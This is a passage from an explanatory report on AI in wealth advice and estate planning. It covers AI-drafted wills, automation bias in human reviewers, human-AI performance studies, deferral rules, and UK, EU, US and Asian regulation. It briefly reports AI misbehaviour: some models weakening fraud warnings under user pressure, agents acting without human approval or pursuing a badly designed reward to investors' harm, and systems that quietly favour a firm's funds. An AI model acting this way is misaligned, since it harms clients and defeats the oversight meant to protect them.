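Correcting the will itself may be difficult. English courts can currently rectify a clerical error or a failure to understand the founder's instructions, but not words that the drafter chose deliberately but misunderstood. It is unclear how this rule applies to a will drafted by a chatbot. If the chatbot left out a son whom the founder had named in his prompt, the saved prompt would be good evidence of a mistake. If the founder read and adopted a technical clause without understanding it, a court might treat the wording as his own choice. The Law Commission has proposed extending rectification to cases where the drafter misunderstood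 the language, which could help in the second situation. If rectification is not available, the family may be able to agree on a deed of variation.

Khaleej Times' *UAE mother writes ChatGPT into will to guide son's upbringing* (2026) describes an unusual draft will that would require a boy's guardians, after his mother's death, to consult ChatGPT and a written record of her values before major decisions such as changing his school. The guardians would still decide. The draft forbids anyone from presenting ChatGPT as speaking for her, and a human adviser would review the arrangement at least once a year. The will had not yet been registered in October 2026. The founder's trustees could use a similar tool to search his letter of wishes, but its answer to a question he never considered would be a guess.

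Disputes over estates are common, but the statistics do not show whether AI has added to them. *Rise in disputed probate claims* (Today's Wills and Probate) reports more than 1,200 disputed cases filed at the High Court in 2025, up 13%. *High Court inheritance disputes stay at elevated levels, FOI data reveals* (Irwin Mitchell, 2026) gives 126 contested probate cases for the same year, almost unchanged from 2024. The two sources must be counting different things, and neither separates out disputes over AI-drafted wills.

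### People who would otherwise have no will

A bad will may be better than none. The Law Commission cites an estimate that only 53% of UK adults have a will, rising to 69% of those aged 55 and over. MoneyWeek's *Estates without a will hit five-year high* reports that the number of intestate estates rose 17% in a year to 51,140. Some sceptical lawyers accept that AI could help. In Mishcon de Reya's *Britons are increasingly tussling over inheritance* (2026), the disputes lawyer Jessica Medus sees "a genuine access-to-justice argument" for it, but worries that vague drafting will lead to more litigation. In WTOP News' *Can You Use AI to Write Your Will?* (2023), Vanessa Kanaga, an estate lawyer whose company sells drafting software to law firms, says that an AI-drafted will might be better than nothing in very simple cases, if it is valid.

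Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of AI-drafted wills and 2% of lawyer-drafted wills fail, and that every failure leaves the person intestate. AI would then provide working wills for 80 of every 100 people who would otherwise have none, and cause 18 extra failures among every 100 who would otherwise have paid a lawyer. On these figures, AI does more good than harm unless it draws more than about 4.4 people away from lawyers for each person it persuades to make a first will.

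The calculation favours AI too much in one respect, because a valid will with the wrong terms can be worse than intestacy. If the founder signed a valid will that left everything to his second wife, his children could end up with nothing, whereas they would have received about £1.45 million each under intestacy.

Intestacy also does little harm in some of the simplest estates. If a married man with children leaves £250,000, his wife inherits all of it with or without a will. An unmarried partner inherits nothing under the intestacy rules and would have to ask a court for provision, so a cheap will could make a big difference to her. Automated drafting may therefore be most useful to unmarried couples who live together, own one flat and want to leave everything to each other. A well-designed service would ask about marriages, stepchildren, businesses and foreign property before drafting anything.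 It would let such a couple continue, with clear instructions for signing on paper, and refer the founder to a lawyer.

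## Whether human review catches errors

Sending the founder to a lawyer helps only if the lawyer notices the software's errors. The same is true of every rule that puts a person between an AI system and a client. The earlier examples of the review rule were based on the assumption that a reviewer catches 60% of errors.

### What a reviewer needs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A reviewer makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system raised no alert. For example, a lawyer might never ask about the founder's second marriage because the AI draft did not flag it. A reviewer makes a commission error when she follows the system's advice despite evidence against it, for example by approving a draft that leaves the house to one child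 even though the title papers show a joint tenancy.

Nominal approval is a signature from someone who has not assessed what she is signing, as with the trustees in *Turner*. Meaningful review is harder to define. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and found that those calling for "meaningful" oversight do not define it. Under these policies, the reviewer is generally expected to have the power to override the system, to understand how it works and to weigh all the relevant information.

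For wealth advice, a practical test is whether the reviewer would probably notice a serious error and could stop the step before it takes effect. She needs:

- time to read the documents, perhaps an hour for a trust deed and a minute for a small trade
- competence in the subject, so that a portfolio manager is not checking a will
- independent information, such as title papers or a talk with the client, and not only an AI summary
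- authority to refuse, without a penalty for causing delay.

A reviewer's formal authority to refuse a recommendation does little if refusing takes more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. *Wealth Managers Need AI Decision Boundary Before Agents Expand* (Tsipursky, 2026) sensibly advises firms to record why a person changed or stopped a recommendation, since the reasons reveal recurring faults. But if reviewers have to explain only changes and refusals, approving is easier. A firm could avoid this by asking for a one-line reason for every decision, including approvals.

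### People and AI together

The best-known summary of the evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents find the studies and extract the results. Both papers use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
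|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helps people, but a person working with AI usually does worse than the better of the two working alone. The last row of the 2026 column is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself.

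A firm deciding whether to add a human reviewer should first ask whether people or the AI are better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, combining the two raised performance by 0.46 where people were better and lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision-making and the gains in creating content, and that studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. On this evidence, a family adviser may well improve a plan for a widow's children, while someone who changes the output of tested tax software will probably make it worse.

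The 2026 update found better results when people and AI divided the work, and larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations. Green, however, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. These findings are compatible, since an explanation may improve the typical answer and still make a bad one more convincing. The update's comparisons are exploratory, results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

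Average performance is also an incomplete guide for a wealth firm, because a reviewer can stop the rare, expensive mistakes it wants to avoid while lowering average accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer corrects 12 of them but spoils 2% of the 980 sound ones, which adds about 20 new errors and raises the total from 20 to about 28. Her work is still worthwhile if the errors she corrected included a ruinous trust and the ones she introduced were small trades, but the firm should subtract the harm she does from the losses she prevents.

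Better software may make the reviewer less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites a study of radiologists whose accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

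Other research is more encouraging about experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their own jobs. There are few studies here, but they are a reason not to assume that trust lawyers will show the same bias as paid online participants.

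### Bankers with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few field studies in finance. In it, 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank advised whether customers should invest in particular personal loans. Each banker judged ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating, and had the final say. A correct recommendation could earn the banker €10. The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans, and it predicted defaults with 73% accuracy on test data.

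The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of the 270 cases, so they were not simply approving its output. Their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the AI's, though the difference could be due to chance. These figures imply that the banker was right in roughly 45% of disagreements.

These bankers had competence, authority and a reason to try, but they were given only the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. An adviser who knows the family also has independent information. The bankers assessed all ten loans in about ten minutes, which is fast. The study was small, and its AI dated from 2021 and was not a language model.

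Yang and colleagues then offered the advice to the bank's customers (137, according to HEC Paris). Customers followed it more closely when told that a banker had worked with the AI than when told it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. An online follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable, but found no sign that they expected better advice. The extra trust left customers better off because most of the advice was sound. If the advice had been bad, the same trust would presumably have increased their losses.

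Closer supervision may help more. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk had four chatbots score the 35 shares in Spain's main stock index every month for ten months. In the most heavily supervised version, a person went through each answer and had the chatbot fix wrong sums, old data and misread ratios. They concluded that models can beat the market with this kind of guidance, but that the guidance takes substantial human work. Few advisers could spend that long on each recommendation. The researchers also treat the supervised version as an upper bound, and ten months is a short time to judge stock-picking.

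### Spotting fraud

In some tasks, people may be worse than AI at catching problems. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) had seven models and 1,201 American adults act as adviser to someone considering an investment. Six of the 12 investments were frauds or close to it, such as a fund claiming returns of 40% a year with almost no volatility. Three were legitimate but risky, and three were sound. The investor either asked for an honest assessment or showed obvious enthusiasm, then pressed the adviser in later messages.

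| Investment | People who endorsed it | Models' endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 13.3% (neutral request), 14.1% (enthusiastic request) | 0% |
| Risky but legitimate | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Sound | 78.3% | 44.1% |

The investor's enthusiasm made almost no difference to whether people endorsed frauds, so those who did had mostly failed to recognise them. Among those who gave a warning, 16–26% dropped it under pressure, depending on the type of fraud and the wording of the first request. The models did so in 0–8% of cases, though GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by more than two points on a five-point scale after a single message of pressure.

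None of this evidence comes from licensed advisers. Powdthavee recruited ordinary adults through Prolific, an online research panel, and asked them to answer as a knowledgeable adviser would. On a financial literacy test, 77.5% scored at least four out of five, but even that group dropped 13–23% of its warnings, so general knowledge is evidently not enough to prevent this. A licensed adviser also has professional training, a compliance department and a licence to lose, which should make her more careful, although she may earn commission on a sale, which could have the opposite effect. Powdthavee leaves the comparison with professionals open.

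The models' 0% endorsement rate is less certain than it looks. GPT-4o, one of the seven models tested, graded all the answers. When a newer Claude model regraded 250 of them, the two graders agreed perfectly on whether an answer contained a warning but poorly on whether it endorsed the investment. Claude counted endorsements in 20.0% of answers and GPT-4o in 3.2%, and it is unclear whether these figures cover only the frauds. The finding that the models nearly always gave a warning is more reliable.

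The experiment compared people with models, but no one in it reviewed a model's answer. If the result extends to professionals, it supports having software check the adviser. A firm could require a second opinion before an adviser dismisses an AI's fraud warning. The firm would need to limit false alarms because, as Powdthavee notes, people may get used to ignoring a model that warns too often.

### When oversight protects the system

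Green argues that people review badly, and that requiring human oversight can also do harm because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. The requirement also lets the managers who chose the system blame the employee who approved its output, although she had little say in how it works.

Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest, in sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some decisions, so there is no reason to use one that may only support what the judge would have decided anyway.

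A wealth firm could repeat this pattern. It might buy a portfolio model that relies too much on one questionnaire answer, assure clients that an adviser approves every recommendation, and give the adviser two minutes to review each one. If a client lost money, the firm would blame the adviser. This would work commercially because clients are more willing to follow advice when a person is involved, as the savings bank's customers were.

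There are good replies to parts of this argument. Much of Green's evidence comes from laypeople, courts and police forces, and he acknowledges an evaluation in which American child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A signature can also serve purposes other than catching errors. A trustee must exercise her own discretion, and a client's signed statement can help prove a mistake in court. Those purposes justify a signature, but they do not entitle a firm to advertise it as a safety check.

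Green would keep people involved in decisions, but before a government agency could use an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. A private firm has no voters to approve its plans, but it can produce the evidence. It could add known errors to the reviewer's queue, count how many she finds, and remove the rest before they reach a client.

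This would be a better measure than how often she disagrees with the AI. A careful reviewer of an excellent system will rarely override it, and the German bankers overrode theirs often without improving the results. Yet some of the guidance Green reviewed treats a decision as effectively automated if the person almost never overrides the system.

### Letting the system choose what to refer

A firm that cannot review everything may let the software decide which cases need a person. The oldest method is Chow's rule, from 1970. The system estimates the probability *q* that its best answer is correct. Let *c* be the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. The system refers the case when

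1 − q > c

The system refers a case to a human when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which referral costs a fifth as much as an error (c = 0.2), so the system must be more than 80% confident before it acts. That ratio would fit a $300 review and a $1,500 error. With the same review cost, the system would need 99% confidence if an error cost $30,000 and 99.985% if it cost $2 million. No firm should believe a confidence estimate that high for a decision about a family trust.

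Chow's rule assumes that the person is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. Learning to defer drops that assumption. In this method, which *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) traces to Madras and colleagues, the system also learns where human experts do well. If *h* is the reviewer's chance of error on a similar case, the system should refer it when

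(1 − q) − h > c

With c = 0.2, a system that is 70% sure would refer the case under Chow's rule. If the reviewer is wrong 25% of the time on such cases, referral reduces the chance of error by five percentage points, which is less than c, so a system using learning to defer would keep the case. But the system needs past cases with known outcomes to estimate *h*, and a firm has very few of these for wills, though it has plenty for loans.

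Both methods fail when the system lacks a fact and nothing indicates that it is missing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a system to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, often because the available facts do not settle the answer, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The widow's file appears neither ambiguous nor unusual. Like thousands of others, it shows a healthy portfolio, two adult children and a wish to provide for them.

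Suppose a standard trust would suit 97 of every 100 families with identical files. The system can correctly report 97% confidence for a widow who is one of the other three, because nobody recorded her disabled grandson. If plans above 95% confidence skip human review, hers goes through. A threshold high enough to stop it would also stop the other 99, because their files are the same, and the firm would have to review every such trust. If the firm's records don't show which trusts harmed a grandchild's benefits, the system may report 99.9% confidence and overstate its reliability.

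Learning to defer has the same limit. A system trained this way may learn that advisers generally do better than software on family trusts and refer all such cases to them, but it cannot single out this widow's case.

### Two hundred approvals a day

A reviewer who approves 200 recommendations a day at two minutes each spends 400 minutes on them, which leaves 80 minutes of an eight-hour day for breaks, phone calls and cases that need more time. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she will encounter about four errors a day. If better software cuts the rate to 0.1%, she will encounter about one a week, or one in every 1,000 approvals. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of aviation, medical and military studies, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain.

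A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 200 cases a day could prevent more losses by spending those 400 minutes on the cases with the most money at risk. In a hypothetical example, 180 of the cases are trades that could each lose $500, and 20 are transfers that could each lose $200,000. At a 2% error rate, about 3.6 trades and 0.4 transfers go wrong on an average day. If a two-minute review catches 10% of errors, reviewing every case prevents about $8,200 of losses a day. If she skips the trades, spends 20 minutes on each transfer and catches 60% of the errors in them, she prevents $48,000. Reviewing the trades as carefully would take nine more reviewers and prevent another $1,080 a day. The catch rates are invented, and a firm should measure its own.

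| Method | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Any error the reviewer can see, before the step takes effect | Very little time for each case |
| Review by category | Errors in the kinds of step the firm has listed, such as trusts and large gifts | Serious cases outside the list |
| Random audit | Recurring faults in cases nobody else has checked | Usually comes after the step, and misses most individual cases |

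*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop", and one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance as "over the loop". Most wealth firms will probably need both. Mandatory review of certain categories of decision suits steps that nobody can undo, because the firm can identify a trust or a large gift without knowing what is missing from the file. For the remaining cases, where mistakes are easy to correct, a confidence threshold can determine which ones a person reviews.

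Random audits can test whether the categories and thresholds are right if the sample is large enough. If 1% of automated cases share a fault, checking 50 cases gives an auditor about a 39% chance of seeing it, while checking 300 gives a 95% chance. The auditor also has to look beyond the file. If she phones the widow and asks about her family, she may learn of the grandson. By then the trustees may already own the portfolio, but the firm can add a question about grandchildren before it advises the next client.

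## What regulators require

No general rule in American, British or EU financial regulation requires a person to approve investment advice before a client receives it. Regulators hold the firm, and sometimes a named manager, responsible for the advice and largely let the firm decide where people should step in. A few exceptions exist, and several come from data protection law or from rules written before software could do much of an adviser's job. This approach also depends on there being a regulated firm to hold responsible, and there may not be one when somebody asks a general-purpose chatbot what to do with an inheritance.

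### Who answers for the advice

The EU has the most explicit rule. Under the detailed regulation that accompanies MiFID II, a firm that advises clients or manages portfolios through an automated system remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, stated that a firm's management body is responsible for the firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA also expects firms to control staff's use of public chatbots. If an adviser pasted the retired engineer's details into ChatGPT and passed on the portfolio it suggested, the firm would be responsible for the advice.

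The SEC relies on the adviser's fiduciary duty. In 2018, the robo-adviser Wealthfront settled a case for $250,000 after falsely telling clients that it monitored their accounts for wash sales, which are repurchases that cancel the tax benefit of selling at a loss. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in its tax-loss programme. In 2022, three Schwab companies paid $187 million over a robo-adviser that kept part of each portfolio in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that this would lower clients' returns in most market conditions, while Schwab earned money by lending the cash out. The firms neither admitted nor denied the findings. Both cases concerned what the firms had told clients about their programmes, regardless of whether a person had approved the individual trades.

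Ruppert states that FINRA intends its rules for brokers to be technology-neutral and that they still apply when a firm uses generative AI. His January 2026 observations on AI agents add no new requirements.

The UK goes further by holding individuals responsible. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime requires them to make named people responsible for particular parts of the business. To discipline a manager for a firm's breach, the FCA must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken. She cannot shift the blame to the software, which is not a legal person. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA's consistent message is that firms cannot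 outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models.

Singapore has relied more on guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that would make a firm's board and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion.

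A rule that makes the firm responsible spares a client with an unsuitable portfolio from having to find out which supplier's model went wrong. It also gives the firm a reason to test a system before buying it, and it does not go out of date when the technology changes.

But a firm may be responsible for a model it barely controls. Many firms told the Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), that they have limited visibility into the models they buy and limited control over them. A supplier can update a model overnight, and the senior manager is then responsible for advice from a version nobody at her firm has tested. She can reduce this risk by insisting on notice of changes and by rerunning old cases on the new version before it goes live. Doing so would also help to show that she took reasonable steps.

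Firms are mostly held responsible after the client has lost money, and compensation may not cover the loss. The most that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, can order a firm to pay is less than £500,000. If bad advice cost the widow her £2 million portfolio, she would have to choose between the capped award and a court claim for the whole loss, because in English law a client who accepts the ombudsman's award cannot sue the firm for the rest. A firm that expects to pay for its mistakes will take care to avoid them, but this is less reassuring to a client whose loss is larger than the firm can pay.

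### What oversight regulators expect

In February 2017, SEC staff issued guidance suggesting that robo-advisers tell clients how far people are involved in managing their accounts, for example that staff oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each account. ESMA's suitability guidelines require a firm to explain the extent of human involvement and whether the client can ask to deal with a person. Neither document sets a minimum level of human involvement. A firm whose staff never look at individual accounts can comply if it makes that clear and its advice is otherwise sound.

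Both regulators pay closer attention to the questionnaire. In their 2017 guidance, SEC staff advised firms to consider whether it gathers enough information and what happens when answers conflict. A program could alert the client to the conflict or flag the case for someone at the firm to follow up. In the later experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, asking about a changed answer almost eliminated the effect of a mistake. The SEC staff guidance also covered testing the code before and after launch.

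In 2023, the SEC proposed regulating the technology itself, covering systems that predict or guide investors' behaviour, including analytics that decide what a customer sees in an app. A firm would have had to identify any use of such a system that put its own interests ahead of the investor's, and then eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The proposal resembles Lange's view of what AI developers owe their users. It also addressed a problem that human review handles badly, because an adviser who sees one recommendation cannot tell that the system slightly favours the firm's own funds across 10,000 clients.

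Opponents argued that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, and the older duties still apply. An adviser must therefore disclose such a conflict and obtain informed consent, but need not remove the conflict from the software.

On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA considers it good practice for human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. It also wants clear routes for escalating problems and trained people to oversee the AI. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to challenge a decision.

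Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm should be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using them. It expects the FCA to demand more as systems become more autonomous. But the publication creates no new requirements, so each firm still decides how long a review should last and how many errors a reviewer should catch. This flexibility makes sense because one firm may use AI to take notes while another uses it to run portfolios. But it also leaves "meaningful" as open to interpretation as Green found it in government policies, so a firm with a two-minute review could sincerely believe it complies.

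The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* describes an FCA example in which a firm's chatbot checks conversations against a regularly updated list of signs of vulnerability and flags customers who may need a human adviser. If the widow mentioned that her son had asked her for money again, such a system could pass her to a person before it discussed gifts. It would miss her if she didn't mention him. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA has warned against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without testing and safeguards.

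Mills calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may be overloaded, badly informed or too ready to accept the model's output. He thinks firms should decide where they need human approval, what reviewers see and how they record a challenge, based on the risk and whether the action can be reversed. He concludes that the UK framework is sound overall and examines where AI will strain it.

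| UK rules | Work well when the person is | Under pressure when the person is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Operator, collaborator or consultant | Observer | Showing that anyone had meaningful control |
| Consumer Duty | Operator, collaborator or consultant | Observer | Showing that the client understood and did well |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Operator or collaborator | Approver | Constant personal recommendations that resemble regulated advice |
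| Regulatory perimeter | Operator | Consultant | Influence from companies that need no authorisation |

In the table, rules that make a known firm responsible appear to remain workable longer than rules that depend on classifying an activity. The consultant-level entries need some caution because Mills bases them on his milder description of that level, in which the AI recommends and the human decides. If the system instead leads and only asks the adviser for preferences, a senior manager may start having trouble showing real control sooner than the table indicates.

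Mills recommends that the FCA explain how the existing rules apply to more autonomous systems, including what counts as reasonable steps for a senior manager. Firms want this too, and none argued for changing who is accountable. A manager's best evidence of reasonable steps is probably a test of whether her reviewers catch planted errors. The rules don't prescribe this test, but a manager who had never checked whether her reviewers notice mistakes would struggle to call her oversight meaningful.

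### Authority for an agent to act

An agent that can move money raises problems beyond the oversight of its advice. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. Ruppert repeats the report's list of risks, which includes agents that act without human validation, take steps too complicated to audit, or pursue a badly designed reward in ways that harm investors. He presents agents acting without human approval as a risk for firms to manage, and FINRA has not banned the practice.

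The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) on 24 November. The Paypers reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that initiate transactions, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A firm that uses such agents should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy they have, what risks they create and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

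Firms must also prepare for customers who act through their own AI agents. Suppose the widow's agent instructs her wealth manager to sell £50,000 of shares. The FCA expects the firm to work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the widow has consented to, what the agent may do, and how she can get help if something goes wrong. The firm should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents, and what liability it would take on by doing so. According to The Paypers, the FCA leaves these choices to the firm and does not require a person to confirm every instruction.

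Mills recommends a more standardised approach, in which an agent acts under a verifiable mandate that sets out its scope, its limits and how the client can revoke it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this would require separate identities for the client and the agent, so that a firm can tell who is acting and on whose behalf. The UK does not yet define an agent's identity. The DRCF, a forum of the UK's financial, competition, communications and data regulators, suggests that an agent's authority could expire once its task is complete. If the widow asked an agent to find a mortgage, its authority would end when she secured one. Financial Institutions News reports that all four regulators agree that agents fall within their existing regimes.

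A mandate for a widow might let an AI agent move up to £5,000 a month between her own accounts until the end of the year, and forbid gifts, transfers to a trust and acceptance of any inheritance. Such a mandate is much safer than a general instruction to look after her money. The exclusions matter most, because revoking the mandate protects her only from the agent's future actions.

The published proposals barely address the loss of mental capacity, which is common among older clients. In English law, an ordinary power of attorney lapses when the person who gave it loses capacity. A lasting power of attorney can continue, but only if she chose a human attorney or a trust corporation while she still had capacity, and someone registered the document. If the widow develops dementia, her AI agent may carry on paying bills and selling shares under a mandate she can no longer understand or revoke.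 The DRCF suggests prominent requests to renew consent, which would help if someone who knew her saw the reply. A request she could approve by pressing a button would give little evidence that she still understood the mandate.

Existing payment systems provide an accidental safeguard. Mills notes that they assume human approval, so an agent often has to wait for its user to authorise a payment. He treats this as an obstacle to useful services, and it is one for routine payments such as a gas bill. But the interruption may be worth keeping for a client about to fund an irrevocable trust, even after the technology no longer requires it.

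The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Mills would prefer to develop the standards through open finance, the project to let customers share their financial data between firms, but accepts that agents may spread faster than the project matures. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will also extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses would be especially useful for deciding where people are needed, because they include errors a reviewer caught in time.

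Most firms have yet to test these limits. Legal 500 reports that, in an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These results cover only those firms, not the whole sector.

### Decisions reserved for people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known candidate for a rule that reserves decisions for humans. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A firm may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the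 outcome.

Article 22 has a limited effect on investment advice. If a program recommends a portfolio and the client decides whether to buy it, the program has not made the final decision. If she has hired the firm to manage her money automatically, the firm can probably rely on the contract or her consent to justify automated decisions. Article 22 then gives her, at most, the right to complain to a person afterwards. That helps if the firm can reverse a trade, but it is too late once a transfer to a trust is complete.

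The EU's Court of Justice has made nominal human approval riskier for firms. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank employee makes the final decision but always follows the score. By the same reasoning, a wealth firm that rejects clients on the basis of an automated risk score may need more than an employee's signature.

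The UK has since relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions as long as the firm offers safeguards, including human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, and could apply if software inferred from a client's messages that she had dementia and then froze her account.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, and those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The list does not include investment advice, tax planning or estate planning. The rules could still apply to a wealth manager's use of AI to decide whether to lend to a client.

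Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. They generally do not have to approve each output, so this requirement also does not reserve decisions for humans.

Some older American rules are stricter. Under FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts, a broker may not exercise discretion until the customer has given written authority to a "stated individual", and the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. An AI agent is hard to describe as a stated individual. The rule does not cover investment advisers, so an advisory firm can let a program rebalance the same portfolio without anyone approving the trades. The risk to the client's savings is the same in both cases, and she may not know which kind of firm she is using.

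Hong Kong comes closest to reserving part of the advice itself for humans. In November 2024, its Securities and Futures Commission classed the use of language models for investment advice as high-risk. It expects a person to check the model's output for factual accuracy before the client receives it.

| Rule | What a person has to do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's discretionary accounts rule | Hold the customer's written authority and approve orders promptly | American brokers |
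| Hong Kong's 2024 circular | Check the facts before the client receives the output | Licensed firms that use language models for investment advice |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reconsider the decision if the client asks | Significant automated decisions based on a contract or consent |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | High-risk systems, such as those that assess individuals' credit |

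Hong Kong's check for factual accuracy would catch an invented fund or a wrong fee, but it is less likely to reveal that a correctly described fund is unsuitable for the client.

One American rule limits human involvement in advice. Small investment advisers normally register with a state, but an internet adviser may register with the SEC if it advises all its clients only through an interactive website or app. An employee who gave a confused client personal advice by phone could jeopardize the firm's eligibility. The exemption determines which regulator supervises the firm, and it shows how far the SEC has accepted advice from software alone.

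Mills would hold the FCA to a stricter standard than he proposes for firms. He recommends that the regulator use AI in its own supervision up to the approver level but not at the observer level, with human supervisors responsible for key decisions. He sets no such ceiling for wealth managers, although he doubts that full autonomy would fit the current framework or be acceptable to the British public. The difference is defensible because the FCA exercises public power and a firm it disciplines cannot move to another regulator. A trust beneficiary usually cannot leave either, so a similar ceiling might suit trustees.

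Financial regulators reserve very little of a wealth adviser's work for people. The firmest requirements for human involvement come from trust law, which makes trustees exercise their own discretion, and from the law of wills, which requires human witnesses. Circular 230 also holds individual tax practitioners to standards that do not apply to chatbots.

This restraint helps keep advice affordable. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional regulated advice, according to Mills, and requiring a human to approve every recommendation would raise the price for everyone else. A client with £2 million can afford a £300 review, but the same fee would take 3% of a £10,000 portfolio. The weakness of the approach is that it treats a rebalancing trade and an irreversible transfer in much the same way, and relies on each firm to distinguish between them.

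### Chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter

A company needs FCA authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified kind of investment or product, by way of business. Advising on investments is a specified activity, but giving general information about them is not. Advice generally involves a personal recommendation based on the client's circumstances. The FCA has warned that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it.

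If the widow asks a chatbot what an index fund is, the answer is information, and the provider needs no authorisation to give it. If she gives her age, income and holdings and asks whether to sell a particular fund, the reply may look exactly like regulated advice. It is less clear whether the provider of a general-purpose chatbot is advising on investments by way of business. If she asks whether to put her money in a trust or how to word her will, much of the answer would fall outside financial regulation even if a person gave it.

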